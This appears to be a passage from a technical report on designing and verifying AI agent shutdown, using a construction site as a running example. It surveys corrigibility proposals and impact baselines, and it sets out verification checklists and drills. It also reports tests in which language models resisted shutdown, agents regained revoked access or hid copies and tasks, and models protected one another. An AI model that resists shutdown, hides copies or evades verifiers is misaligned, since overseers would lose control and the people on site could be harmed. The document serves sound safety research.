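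Conitzer suggests giving the agent the goal of shutting down by pressing the button. An agent that values only pressing the button may find a way to press it without turning off, and one that values only being off may get there in some destructive way. The combined goal would rule out digging through the site's power cable, and it would leave whoever wires the button to decide what happens to the machines. If pressing it makes the crane controller lower its load before the agent's copies lose power, the shutdown can include the machines even though the agent's goal doesn't mention them. This looks like the best of the three goals for a building site.

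Even so, the agent chooses when to shut down. Conitzer worries that people could come to depend on such a system before it finally works out how to switch itself off. On the site, it might switch itself off at three on a Sunday morning, with nobody near the pumps. In a winter closure, the operator wants the agent back in spring, so the shutdown is meant to be temporary. Goldstein and Robinson think an agent seeking a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop people from disabling it permanently while it is off.

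### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

Thornley proposes to solve the shutdown problem by training agents to satisfy a condition he calls "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is roughly the agent's life, a sequence of states and actions, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. A POST-agent can prefer one ten-step trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a ten-step and a twenty-step trajectory.

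With some further conditions, this produces an agent that won't give up anything to change how long it runs. Suppose the site agent counts panels. If it allows a shutdown, it has a 90% chance of stopping today with 10 panels up and a 10% chance of stopping tomorrow with 30. Resisting loses it one panel and reverses the chances, so it has a 10% chance of stopping today with 9 and a 90% chance of stopping tomorrow with 29. An ordinary maximiser compares the averages, 12 and 27, and resists. A POST-agent compares 10 with 9 for stopping today and 30 with 29 for stopping tomorrow, ignores the chances, and allows the shutdown.

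This agent can now choose between the two kinds of crane software. If a trajectory ends when the copies stop, the choice doesn't affect its length. Software that ignores orders takes less work to write, so it gives slightly more panels at every length, and the agent chooses it. If the trajectory ends only when the last machine comes to rest, this software also makes longer trajectories more likely. But the agent is neutral about length, so it still compares panels at each length and makes the same choice, even if the difference is only one panel, as in Theorem 6.

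Thornley discusses a similar case, which he calls accidental resistance. A factory-building agent might put its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. He proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. For the crane, the lease and a separate power switch would be enough. He also argues that exact copies of a POST-agent will be POST-agents too, and that making a capable copy without this property would be hard. This argument applies better to the fourteenth copy of the site agent than to the crane software, which isn't a copy.

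The condition doesn't help with the hanging panel. If the panel falls an hour after the trajectory ends, the fall isn't part of any trajectory. Including the machines in the definition would cover the fall, but the agent would then need preferences about falling panels, which somebody would have to specify.

Training doesn't settle where a trajectory ends either. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents towards POST in gridworlds, small maps where an agent moves between squares and collects coins. The agent can step on a button to make the game last longer, and the training rewards it for bringing about short and long games equally often. Everything on the map stops with the agent when a game ends, so this training can't teach an agent the difference between a suspended program and a parked crane.

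### A stop routine outside the objective

The reader's comment on the Arbital entry also describes a more ordinary design, in which the agent maximises its utility function in an inner loop and a separate outer program can interrupt the loop to run a fixed shutdown routine. The agent doesn't have to value shutting down, and no one has to balance U_S against U_N. Most existing software stops in roughly this way.

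If each of the thirteen copies includes the routine, one order can stop them all, but a fourteenth copy that the agent has started on a rented server without the outer program keeps running. Making the routine itself the goal doesn't help. Under the 99.999% objective, the agent could run the routine on one machine while its copies carry on elsewhere, a loophole described in the comment. Holtman says physical off switches often work for limited systems such as self-driving cars, provided the machine's actuators can't damage the switch. He considers the problem hard once an agent can build or take control of new actuators, which he thinks any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection can do. At the site, leases limit the fourteenth copy's access to the crane, but not what it does elsewhere.

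The test on running machinery depends on how much the routine has to decide. "Brake, hold, and close the valve" is a fixed sequence that a crane controller can store. "Make the site safe" requires checking the panel, the wind and the scaffold, then choosing what to do. If the agent's planner makes that choice, it needs a way to score the options, and that score amounts to a U_S. An outside routine can therefore replace U_S only for stops that need no planning. For other stops, people have to do the planning, or the agent has to run under U_S for a limited time, as it would after the "make safe" order.

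The outer program doesn't give the agent a reason to write crane software that stops, because the agent still gets 100 points for software that ignores the order and 99 for software that obeys it. But the operator can change the 100. Suppose no machine receives a lease until a person has disconnected the agent, given the order and watched the machine come to rest. Software that ignores the order then earns the agent nothing, since the crane never gets permission to move, while software that stops still earns 99. Even an agent that ignores U_S would write software that stops. It would also look for the easiest stop that passes the test, so the person running the test should hang a full load on the hook.

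## Choosing the baseline for "no further effect"

A shutdown utility function that lists forbidden outcomes will always leave some out. A ban on putting solvent in the pit, for example, doesn't cover tipping it down a drain. Another approach is to penalise the agent for any large effect on the world. Tipping solvent down a drain and bricking up a data centre would both be large effects, so nobody would have to list them. Arbital treats a shutdown utility function as a special case of low impact, and Yudkowsky's abortable plans rely on the same idea.

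An effect is a difference between what happens and what would have happened otherwise, so somebody has to say what "otherwise" means. That imagined course of events is the baseline. In the general form used by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

*r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for its task, *s* is the actual state of the world, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* is the distance between them, and *β* sets how much that distance matters. A working agent can still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward is larger than the penalty, but it shouldn't break a vase to save a few steps.

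Choosing the weight *β* is risky. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes designers who start with a weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually. The next small reduction might take them straight from an idle AI to a dangerous one. The weight matters less after a shutdown order, because if no task reward remains, the best action is the one that ends closest to the baseline, whatever the weight. That action depends on the baseline and on how one measures distance from it.

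### Three baselines

- The starting state is the world as it was before the agent began.
- The never-acted baseline is the world as it would be today if the agent had done nothing from the beginning.
- The do-nothing baseline is the world as it will become if the agent does nothing from now on.

Armstrong and Levinstein use a version of the never-acted baseline in which the AI never came on. They imagine sending its start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal, so that "the AI stayed off" is an event with a real probability. The do-nothing baseline comes from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which calls it "stepwise inaction" because the agent recalculates it at every step. For a shutdown, the relevant step is when the order arrives.

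Suppose the site's neighbour has built a garage since the spring. The agent had nothing to do with the garage, but it is still a difference from the starting state. The other two baselines already include it. The half-poured slab is a difference from both the starting state and the never-acted baseline. Under the do-nothing baseline it doesn't count as an effect, because it will still be there if the agent does nothing.

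### Measuring the distance

Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world with millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Write *V* for one combination of their values, *X* for the AI being on and ¬*X* for its being off. One of their penalties is

*R* = max |P(*V* | *X*) − P(*V* | ¬*X*)|

The AI's impact is the largest change it makes to the probability of any combination of the variables' values. The variables needn't matter in themselves, since a powerful AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. Using probabilities also helps to exclude chaotic effects. If an AI's choice of breakfast happens to sway a voter in a very close election, that shouldn't count as high impact, because nobody could have predicted it. The paper contains no experiments.

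Krakovna and colleagues measure which states the agent can still reach. In the simplest version, reach(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from state *s* to state *x*, however long it takes, and 0 if it can't. With *N* possible states, "relative reachability" is

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) × Σ max(reach(*s*′; *x*) − reach(*s*; *x*), 0)

Two vases have four possible states, depending on which are broken. Breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, for a distance of 2/4, and breaking both makes three unreachable, for a distance of 3/4. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred.

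Turner and colleagues count goals instead of states. The designer supplies some extra goals, and *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could achieve goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The method, "attainable utility preservation", uses

penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|

The agent's reward is then its task reward minus *λ* × penalty / scale, where *λ* is a weight like *β* and the scale is usually the sum of the *Q*ᵢ after doing nothing. Because the penalty uses absolute values, becoming better at a goal lowers the reward as much as becoming worse at it. The extra goals don't have to be well chosen. The experiments used 30 random ones by default, and five were enough to prevent side effects.

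### What the gridworld tests found

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt, because eaten sushi is an irreversible change from the start. The other baselines didn't cause this, because they already include the person eating the sushi.

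In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the never-acted baseline, most versions of the agent took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break. Undoing one's own effects to return to the baseline is called offsetting. Some versions that counted only lost options, and ignored how long it would take to recover them, left the vase off the belt. Removing it was reversible and brought them no penalty, so they had nothing to offset. With the do-nothing baseline, no version put the vase back.

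Turner and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the baseline in their own method, attainable utility preservation, across five gridworlds. With the do-nothing baseline, the agent behaved well in all five. With the never-acted baseline it returned a vase to the conveyor belt, and with the starting-state baseline it blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person. The agents in these comparisons had perfect models of their gridworlds, and nobody has a perfect model of a building site.

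### Scoring three actions on the site

Both measures count what the agent can still do, so they suit a shutdown poorly, because a suspended agent can't do anything. In the tests by Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal earned 1 point and usually ended the episode, after which the agent could no longer pursue any of its extra goals. With *λ* above 1, the agent never went to the goal. By the same measure, suspending all thirteen copies would be one of the largest effects the site agent could have. It makes more sense to count what people on the site can still do.

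Suppose in the week after the order they might want to pour the rest of the slab, work in the corner where the pit is, or put up a different building where the slab is. Another contractor dug the pit. It was dry when the agent took over the pumping, and nobody else would have pumped it. The slab would survive a flood.

Before it suspends itself, the agent can dismantle the slab and switch off the pumps, leave everything as it is (so the pumps stop when it does), or set the pumps to run on their own. The table gives one point for each option people gain or lose compared with the baseline. The figures in brackets count only losses.

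| Baseline | What people can do in it | Dismantle the slab | Leave everything | Keep the pumps on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Work in the pit corner; build something else | **1** (1) | 3 (2) | 2 (1) |
| Never acted | Build something else | **0** (0) | 2 (1) | 3 (1) |
| Does nothing from now on | Pour the rest of the slab | 2 (1) | **0** (0) | 1 (0) |

If every change counts as an effect, the starting-state and never-acted baselines favour demolishing useful work, and the do-nothing baseline penalises keeping the pit dry. Weighting the three options differently would change the totals, but removing the slab would still bring the site closer to a world without the slab, and pumping would still take it further from a world where the pit floods.

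The never-acted baseline does worst here because it penalises the pumping as well as the slab, so its ideal shutdown leaves no slab and a flooded pit. If the agent had dug the pit itself, the ground would have stayed dry without the agent, and the row would match the one for the starting state. The baseline's result therefore depends on who dug the pit, which has no bearing on whether the pit ought to flood.

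A never-acted baseline may also reward destroying records. Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures is how much data about the future an observer would need for the evidence to show, by more than ten to one, whether the AI had been on. A site agent scored this way would have a reason to delete its logs and the record of what reinforcement is in the slab, even though the next builder needs that record.

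### Undoing what should be undone

Some offsetting is useful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) distinguishes the results of a task, which the agent should leave alone, from things it did along the way, which it should often reverse. If the site agent took down a length of fence to let a lorry in, it should put the fence back before it stops. The never-acted baseline encourages the agent to put the fence back, but also to break out the slab. The do-nothing baseline encourages neither, and it counts putting the fence back as one more effect.

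The same goes for everything the agent has already set in motion. If the agent does nothing, the panel stays on the hook, the steel arrives tomorrow and the concrete job places its next order at six. Lowering the panel or cancelling the orders therefore departs from the do-nothing baseline.

Krakovna gives a more alarming example in a 2020 post, which Flo summarised for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research. An agent driving a car speeds up on a road where a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. If the agent predicts the collision, it receives the whole penalty when it decides to speed up. After that, the collision is the default, so the agent gains nothing by braking and may even be penalised for it.

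Krakovna suggests going back to the never-acted baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the finished work is intact, which removes the reason to put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that the agent then keeps collecting reward for as long as it runs, so it has a new reason to avoid shutdown. The reward also wouldn't protect the slab if it ends when the shutdown order arrives. Krakovna also suggests restarting the baseline whenever the agent receives a reward, for example when a person signs off a floor. This would protect finished floors but not the half-poured slab. Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal model to protect whatever follows from completing the task, but this wouldn't protect the slab either, because the pour stopped before anything was complete.

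### Counting only lost options

The bracketed figures show the scores if gains are not penalised. Under the do-nothing baseline, keeping the pumps on now scores 0, the same as leaving everything, so the agent has no reason to prefer a dry pit. Under the starting-state baseline, keeping the pumps on now scores the same as dismantling the slab. The never-acted baseline still favours dismantling.

If a measure of side effects ignores gains, an agent may avoid shutdown, because staying on leaves it with more options than being off and so counts only as a gain. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent that could disable its off switch. With the never-acted baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led it to disable the switch when they counted only losses, but not when they also counted gains. Turner and colleagues found that their method also failed this kind of test when it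 counted only losses. However, counting gains discourages improvements that people would welcome.

This conflict seems to come from counting the agent's options. If the measure counts people's options, disabling the switch is a loss, because they can no longer use it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes something similar, a score of 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. It also ranks deference to people above low impact, and low impact above the task, with weights large enough that a lower priority can't outweigh a higher one, so the impact penalty can't give the agent a reason to refuse the order.

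### A prepared routine instead of "nothing"

The do-nothing baseline fails on the pit because doing nothing there is harmful. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where it would crash if it did nothing at any moment. The agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts design a safe policy to serve as the baseline, but say that this takes time and isn't always feasible. They call it an open problem for tasks that need continuous control, which would include the pumps.

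On the site, the routine could be to lower the panel, hand the pumps to a float switch, board the edge of the slab, lock up the drums, cancel the orders and then suspend. People could then pour the rest of the slab and work in the pit corner. Measured against that outcome, dismantling scores 3, leaving everything scores 1, and keeping the pumps running scores 0. If only losses count, the scores are 2, 1 and 0, in the same order.

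Nayebi avoids the problem differently, by defining "nothing" as an imaginary action that leaves the world exactly as it is. This works in his single-round model, and it would favour a dry pit. But on a real site, the frozen world also includes a panel hanging in mid-air and concrete that never sets, so the agent would have a reason to stop the concrete from setting.

A baseline could also come from people's behaviour. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to use the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. For the site, the baseline would be what would happen if the crew made every decision from now on, which is a dry pit as long as the crew knows how to run the pumps. A commenter on Krakovna's post suggests training a simple policy that does what would normally happen and using that as the baseline instead of inaction.

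### The judgement comes back

The objection to all these repairs is that they rely on judgements that impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary. In the discussion of her post, Krakovna says that the baseline should describe what happens by default, not what should happen, because specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment. Someone who writes "hand the pumps to a float switch" has already decided that the pit should stay dry, and could tell the agent to run the routine without using an impact measure.

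The objection is right about the pit. The measure can still help with things that whoever wrote the routine didn't consider, such as the drain, because it penalises any departure from the routine's outcome. But its usefulness depends on what it counts. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The AI may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that produces more waste that is harmless. By mass, six drums of solvent in a drain are also a much smaller effect than 29 tonnes of broken concrete.

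Some researchers accept that people have to choose the baseline. In Overman and Bayati's method (*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, 2026), the designer names a baseline action for each state, which may be "do nothing" or the action with the least known harm. Several overseers, such as smaller AI models, score each proposed action, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and their scores for the baseline action. The system increases the weight on the penalty after a harmful outcome and reduces it after a safe one. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations came close to the researchers' target. Above a certain weight, the agent always takes the baseline action, so on the site the method could be no safer than that action.

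*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise measures harm against a reference action that people specify in advance or take from an existing policy. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to insurance and allows the default to be specified in the contract. An action has a side effect if it changes a listed part of the outside world relative to that default and the agent can't freely reverse the change within agreed limits on time and cost. A builder and an insurer could use such a clause to agree on the shutdown routine before the agent starts work.

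*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) finds that researchers have studied the side effects of language-model agents mostly in evaluations. One method replaces an agent's tools with a model that imitates them, so researchers can find risky actions without causing damage. This method suits emails and payments better than physical systems such as groundwater.

A prepared routine has another advantage over the other baselines because people can rehearse it. In Armstrong and Levinstein's designs, the AI calculates its own penalty from its own predictions, and they worry about what happens if the AI changes the part that makes those predictions. Nobody can observe the site as it would be if the agent had never acted, so the operator would have to accept the agent's account of it. The crew can check the routine's outcome themselves in a drill, as with the pumps.

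## Checking that the shutdown is complete

Ten minutes after the shutdown order, a screen in the site office shows "Agent stopped". The agent's software may have produced that message, and even an accurate message covers only what the software can detect. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece about military uses of AI, describes a hypothetical logistics system that acknowledges an order to stop redirecting shipments while a subagent keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The operator therefore needs evidence from a source other than the agent that each requirement in the definition has been met.

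### Evidence and what it can miss

| Requirement | Evidence from outside the agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No copies running | Lists of running programs from both data centres; the model supplier's record of requests | A copy on a rented server that uses another account |
| No pending tasks | Schedules and queues on the site's computers; phone calls to suppliers | An email asking somebody to do something on Thursday |
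| Credentials revoked | Somebody tries each one, and the system refuses it | Credentials nobody knew about; sessions that were already open |
| Actuators at rest | A person watches, or a camera the agent doesn't control | An arm that sinks a centimetre an hour; a machine waiting for a timer |
| Stored energy released or held | Pressure gauges; a look at the hook, brakes and props | Pressure behind a closed valve; a worn brake that slips later |
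| Residual functions handed over | A named person accepts each one and shows that it works | A pump that copes only in dry weather |
| Unfinished work inspected | An engineer compares the work with the drawings | Missing reinforcement inside the concrete |

Some systems check a credential only when a program logs in, so an open session can keep working after the credential is revoked. To catch this, the tester opens a session before the revocation and tries to use it afterwards. It also helps to give the agent a separate identity from the person who launched it, as an executive at the security company ProCircular recommends in IT Brew. If the agent has been logging in as the site manager, revoking its access locks her out too, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them placed an order.

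Most of these checks pass when a search finds nothing, which means little if the search was poor. The operator can test how thorough the search is by planting harmless tasks beforehand. If she plants 20 and the search finds 19, it probably misses about one real task in 20. It may miss more if the agent hid tasks to keep them running, because the agent will have hidden them better than she hid hers.

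### The independent verifier

Lu assigns these checks to an "independent verifier". After a shutdown, the verifier looks for running programs, pending tasks and remaining access. It records what it checked, the supporting evidence and anything it couldn't resolve. Neither the agent nor the software that carried out the shutdown may alter the verifier's criteria or records. The software must be excluded too, because a program that misses a queue when it cancels tasks will probably miss it again when it checks its own work.

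Lu argues that checking a safety condition can be easier than solving the original task. Someone who doesn't know how to plan a lift can still see that the hook is empty. Lu adds that this isn't true of every safety condition, and the slab is probably an exception, since judging its strength after the pour may be harder than pouring it correctly.

A second AI model could read the logs faster than any person, but it might not be neutral. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which AI models acted to preserve one another. Simple programs that count processes and try credentials are enough for most items in the table, and people can check the machines.

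A successful check confirms only the conditions that the verifier covered. Lu also requires a new check whenever the relevant configuration changes, so rewiring the crane makes any earlier result out of date.

### Lockout and the test for zero energy

Factories have a stricter routine for making sure a machine is off, because technicians put their hands inside it afterwards. The routine is called lockout, and it usually goes like this:

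1. A technician shuts the machine down normally, then opens the switch that isolates it from its power supply.
2. Everyone who will work on the machine puts a personal padlock on the switch and keeps the key.
3. They release or block any stored energy. They let down raised parts, bleed off pressure and wait for the capacitors in the motor's electronics to discharge, which can take several minutes.
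4. They test for zero energy. After making sure that nobody is near the machine, someone presses the start button, sees that nothing moves, and returns the controls to "off". Someone also measures the voltage at the wires, and tries the meter on a live circuit before and after, because a broken meter reads zero too.

American workplace rules require workers to verify the isolation before they start work. If stored energy could build up again to a dangerous level, they have to keep checking until they finish.

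A padlock has an advantage over a revoked credential because software can't open it. The agents in the July incident used software to regain administrator access. The operator could lock out the agent's servers with a padlock too, as long as nobody else's work depends on those servers.

Lockout can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Locking the crane's main switch turns off its red warning lamp, unless the lamp has its own power supply. Following step 3 on the telehandler would lower its arm from under the slab.

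The slab also shows why a building site can't reach zero energy. The energy stored in a raised load is its mass times gravity times its height. The panel, 20 metres up, holds

2,000 × 9.8 × 20 = 392,000 joules.

If the half-poured slab is 3 metres above the ground, it holds

29,000 × 9.8 × 3 = 852,600 joules,

which is more than twice as much. The crane can release the panel's energy safely by lowering it, but only demolition would release the slab's. The check for the slab is therefore whether the props will hold it. Anyone who writes the checks has to list each load along with whatever is holding it up, so that nobody tidies away the support.

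### When the power comes back

If a saw's switch is on when the power fails, the saw starts again as soon as the power returns, perhaps while someone is clearing the blade. The controllers of large motors normally prevent this with a "no-volt release", a circuit breaker that opens when the power fails and stays open until a person resets it.

Owners often set their servers to start up when power returns and relaunch whatever was running, so a ten-second power cut on Sunday could bring back all thirteen copies of the agent. To test for this, the operator disconnects the servers from the network, cuts the power, restores it and looks for copies.

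The pit's pumps, however, must restart by themselves after a power cut. With a no-volt release, a brief cut at midnight would stop them until somebody came to reset them, and the pit can go only six hours without pumping. The operator therefore has to write "must not restart" beside the crane and the servers, and "must restart" beside the pumps.

### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations run a "stand-down drill" before they give agents access to any system. The drill checks that an agent ordered to stand down can no longer reach the organisation's systems and has stopped all activity. Organisations have to test agents as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they accomplish together, as the July incident showed.

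Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* describes a more detailed version for network operators. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a pending message to a supplier and a queued update, then withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then independently checks that the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks have ended and the logs recorded it all. In a second test, the operator hides an instruction in a document the agent has to summarise, to see whether the agent treats it as an order.

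The Eurasia Review piece adds two conditions that suit a building site. People must be able to interrupt the agent within the time the operation allows, and they must show that they can continue essential functions without it, which the weekly pump drill tests. On interruption, the piece reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ended its test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, an automatic stop failed to trigger at OpenAI in September, and staff halted a run by hand two and a half hours after an alert. Either delay would be far too long for a crane, so the site should sometimes run drills with the automatic stop disabled and time how long people take to stop the machine themselves.

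Passing drills is only moderate evidence that the shutdown works. If it fails one time in 20, the chance of passing 52 weekly drills in a row is still 0.95⁵² ≈ 7%, so a year without a failed drill makes that failure rate unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The operator learns more by varying the drills than by repeating the easiest one. For example, the operator could order a shutdown while the agent is lifting a test weight kept close to the ground.

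### Tests on language models

Researchers have also ordered language models to shut down mid-task. Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose results Thorstad summarises, asked thirteen models to solve maths problems that they had to request one at a time. Partway through, each model learned that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

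The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

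Thorstad points out that this was one study of one task, that no model could have done serious harm in it, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. He also cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), Google DeepMind researchers who found that resistance disappeared once models knew how to shut down. None of the three models they tested (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini) resisted, even after learning that a more capable system would replace it. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

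*ShutdownMod* (October 2026) tests seven newer models on 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three collections of software work. It inserts six differently worded shutdown requests at ten sampled points in each task or session, for a total of 7 × 150 × 6 × 10 = 63,000 tests. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check that the request's digital signature is the trusted operator's. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (repairs to existing software), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on recorded sessions with developers.

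The researchers also ran smaller tests without the signature check, and others in which they planted a false shutdown request in data the model read while working. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
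| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that stops readily for the operator may also stop for a forger if it can't check who sent the stop order. A forged order could halt the site's crane in the middle of a lift, so the builder should sign real orders and include forged ones in the drills.

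A signature doesn't guarantee compliance. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason. In the other two collections, fewer than a third of the failures were explicit refusals or postponements, and in most of the rest the model tried to continue its task. Anyone monitoring an agent therefore has to watch what it does rather than wait for it to refuse.

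A low rate for one model also looks worse for thirteen copies. If each copy independently fails to comply 0.3% of the time, the chance that at least one carries on is

1 − 0.997¹³ ≈ 3.8%

and at 11.7% it is about 80%. Identical copies that receive the same order probably won't behave independently. That makes it less likely that any copy fails, but more likely that many fail together.

An agent that recognises a drill may also behave better than it would in a real shutdown. *ShutdownMod* had two other AI models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The average estimate was 0.95 or higher for the two benchmarks and 0.79 for the developer sessions. Drills held at irregular times during ordinary work should be harder to recognise.

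*ShutdownMod* uses "shutdown" to mean that the model chose to stop. The test records the model's response to one request and blocks further work on the task. The researchers caution that choosing to stop doesn't establish a lasting shutdown of the program. Schlatter and colleagues likewise tested whether models kept answering. Neither test involves a suspended load, a pressurised pipe or a pump that needs a new operator. *ShutdownMod* also counts postponement as a failure, so an agent on a building site would fail if it asked for four minutes to lower a suspended panel, but pass if it stopped while the panel was swinging towards a scaffold.

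At least one shutdown test has used a physical robot. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog that patrolled a room containing a large red shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common in simulated trials but didn't eliminate it. Because patrolling a room leaves no construction unfinished, the experiment is better evidence of whether a robot obeys than of the condition in which it leaves its surroundings.

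### A pass-or-fail sheet for the site

The sheet below is for a "stop now" order when a crew is on call and the pit has float switches. Each time limit starts when the order is given.

| Item | Evidence | Who signs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines at rest | Controller logs; a camera the agent doesn't control | Watchman | 81 seconds |
| No copies running | Program lists; no requests to the model from the site's accounts | Data-centre staff | 30 minutes |
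| Credentials refused | Somebody tries each one, plus a session that was already open | IT staff | 30 minutes |
| Pumps handed over | Somebody lifts each float and the pump starts | Duty engineer | 2 hours |
| Panel on the ground, crane's arm free to turn | Inspection | Crane technician | 2 hours |
| Crane locked out, warning lamp lit | Somebody tries the start button and looks at the lamp | Crane technician | 3 hours |
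| Slab made safe | Inspection of props, edge board, cover and fence | Engineer | 4 hours |
| Six drums in the locked store | Count and weight | Crew leader | 4 hours |
| Concrete job, subagent and steel order stopped | Schedules; confirmation from the other companies | Office manager | Before 6 a.m. |
| Nothing restarts | Power cut and restored; second search for copies and tasks | Data-centre staff | 24 hours |

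Where delay does harm, the time limit for the check should be the time until the harm begins minus the time needed to fix a problem. For example, if the water in the pit is at 30 centimetres when the order arrives and rises 10 centimetres an hour, it will reach the harmful level of 60 centimetres in three hours. Fetching and starting a spare pump takes an hour, so the check has to happen within two hours.

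The shutdown passes only if every item passes, and an item that nobody could check counts as a failure. This will produce some false alarms. If each of the ten items has a 1% chance of wrongly failing, about 10% of sound shutdowns will fail. That seems acceptable, since a false alarm usually requires only another inspection. If the operator has kept a reduced agent, the sheet also stays open until that agent's authority ends.

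Suppose the shutdown order comes at 18:00, with 25 centimetres of water in the pit. The last machine stops within 81 seconds. By 18:30 no copies of the agent are running, no tasks are waiting and every system rejects its credentials. This shutdown would be complete if shutting down meant only stopping all the agent's programs.

On Monday, however, after the last drill, a technician turned the selector switches on both pumps to "remote", so they now run only on the agent's commands. The crew is busy with the panel, and nobody lifts the floats. At 19:30 the water reaches 40 centimetres and the alarm calls the duty engineer. She arrives at 20:10, finds the water at 47 centimetres and turns both switches to "automatic". The pumps start and the pit is unharmed, but the shutdown has failed, because nobody had taken over the pumps by 20:00. If a storm had raised the water by 40 centimetres an hour,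 the alarm would have come sooner, but the water would still have passed 60 centimetres ten minutes before she arrived.
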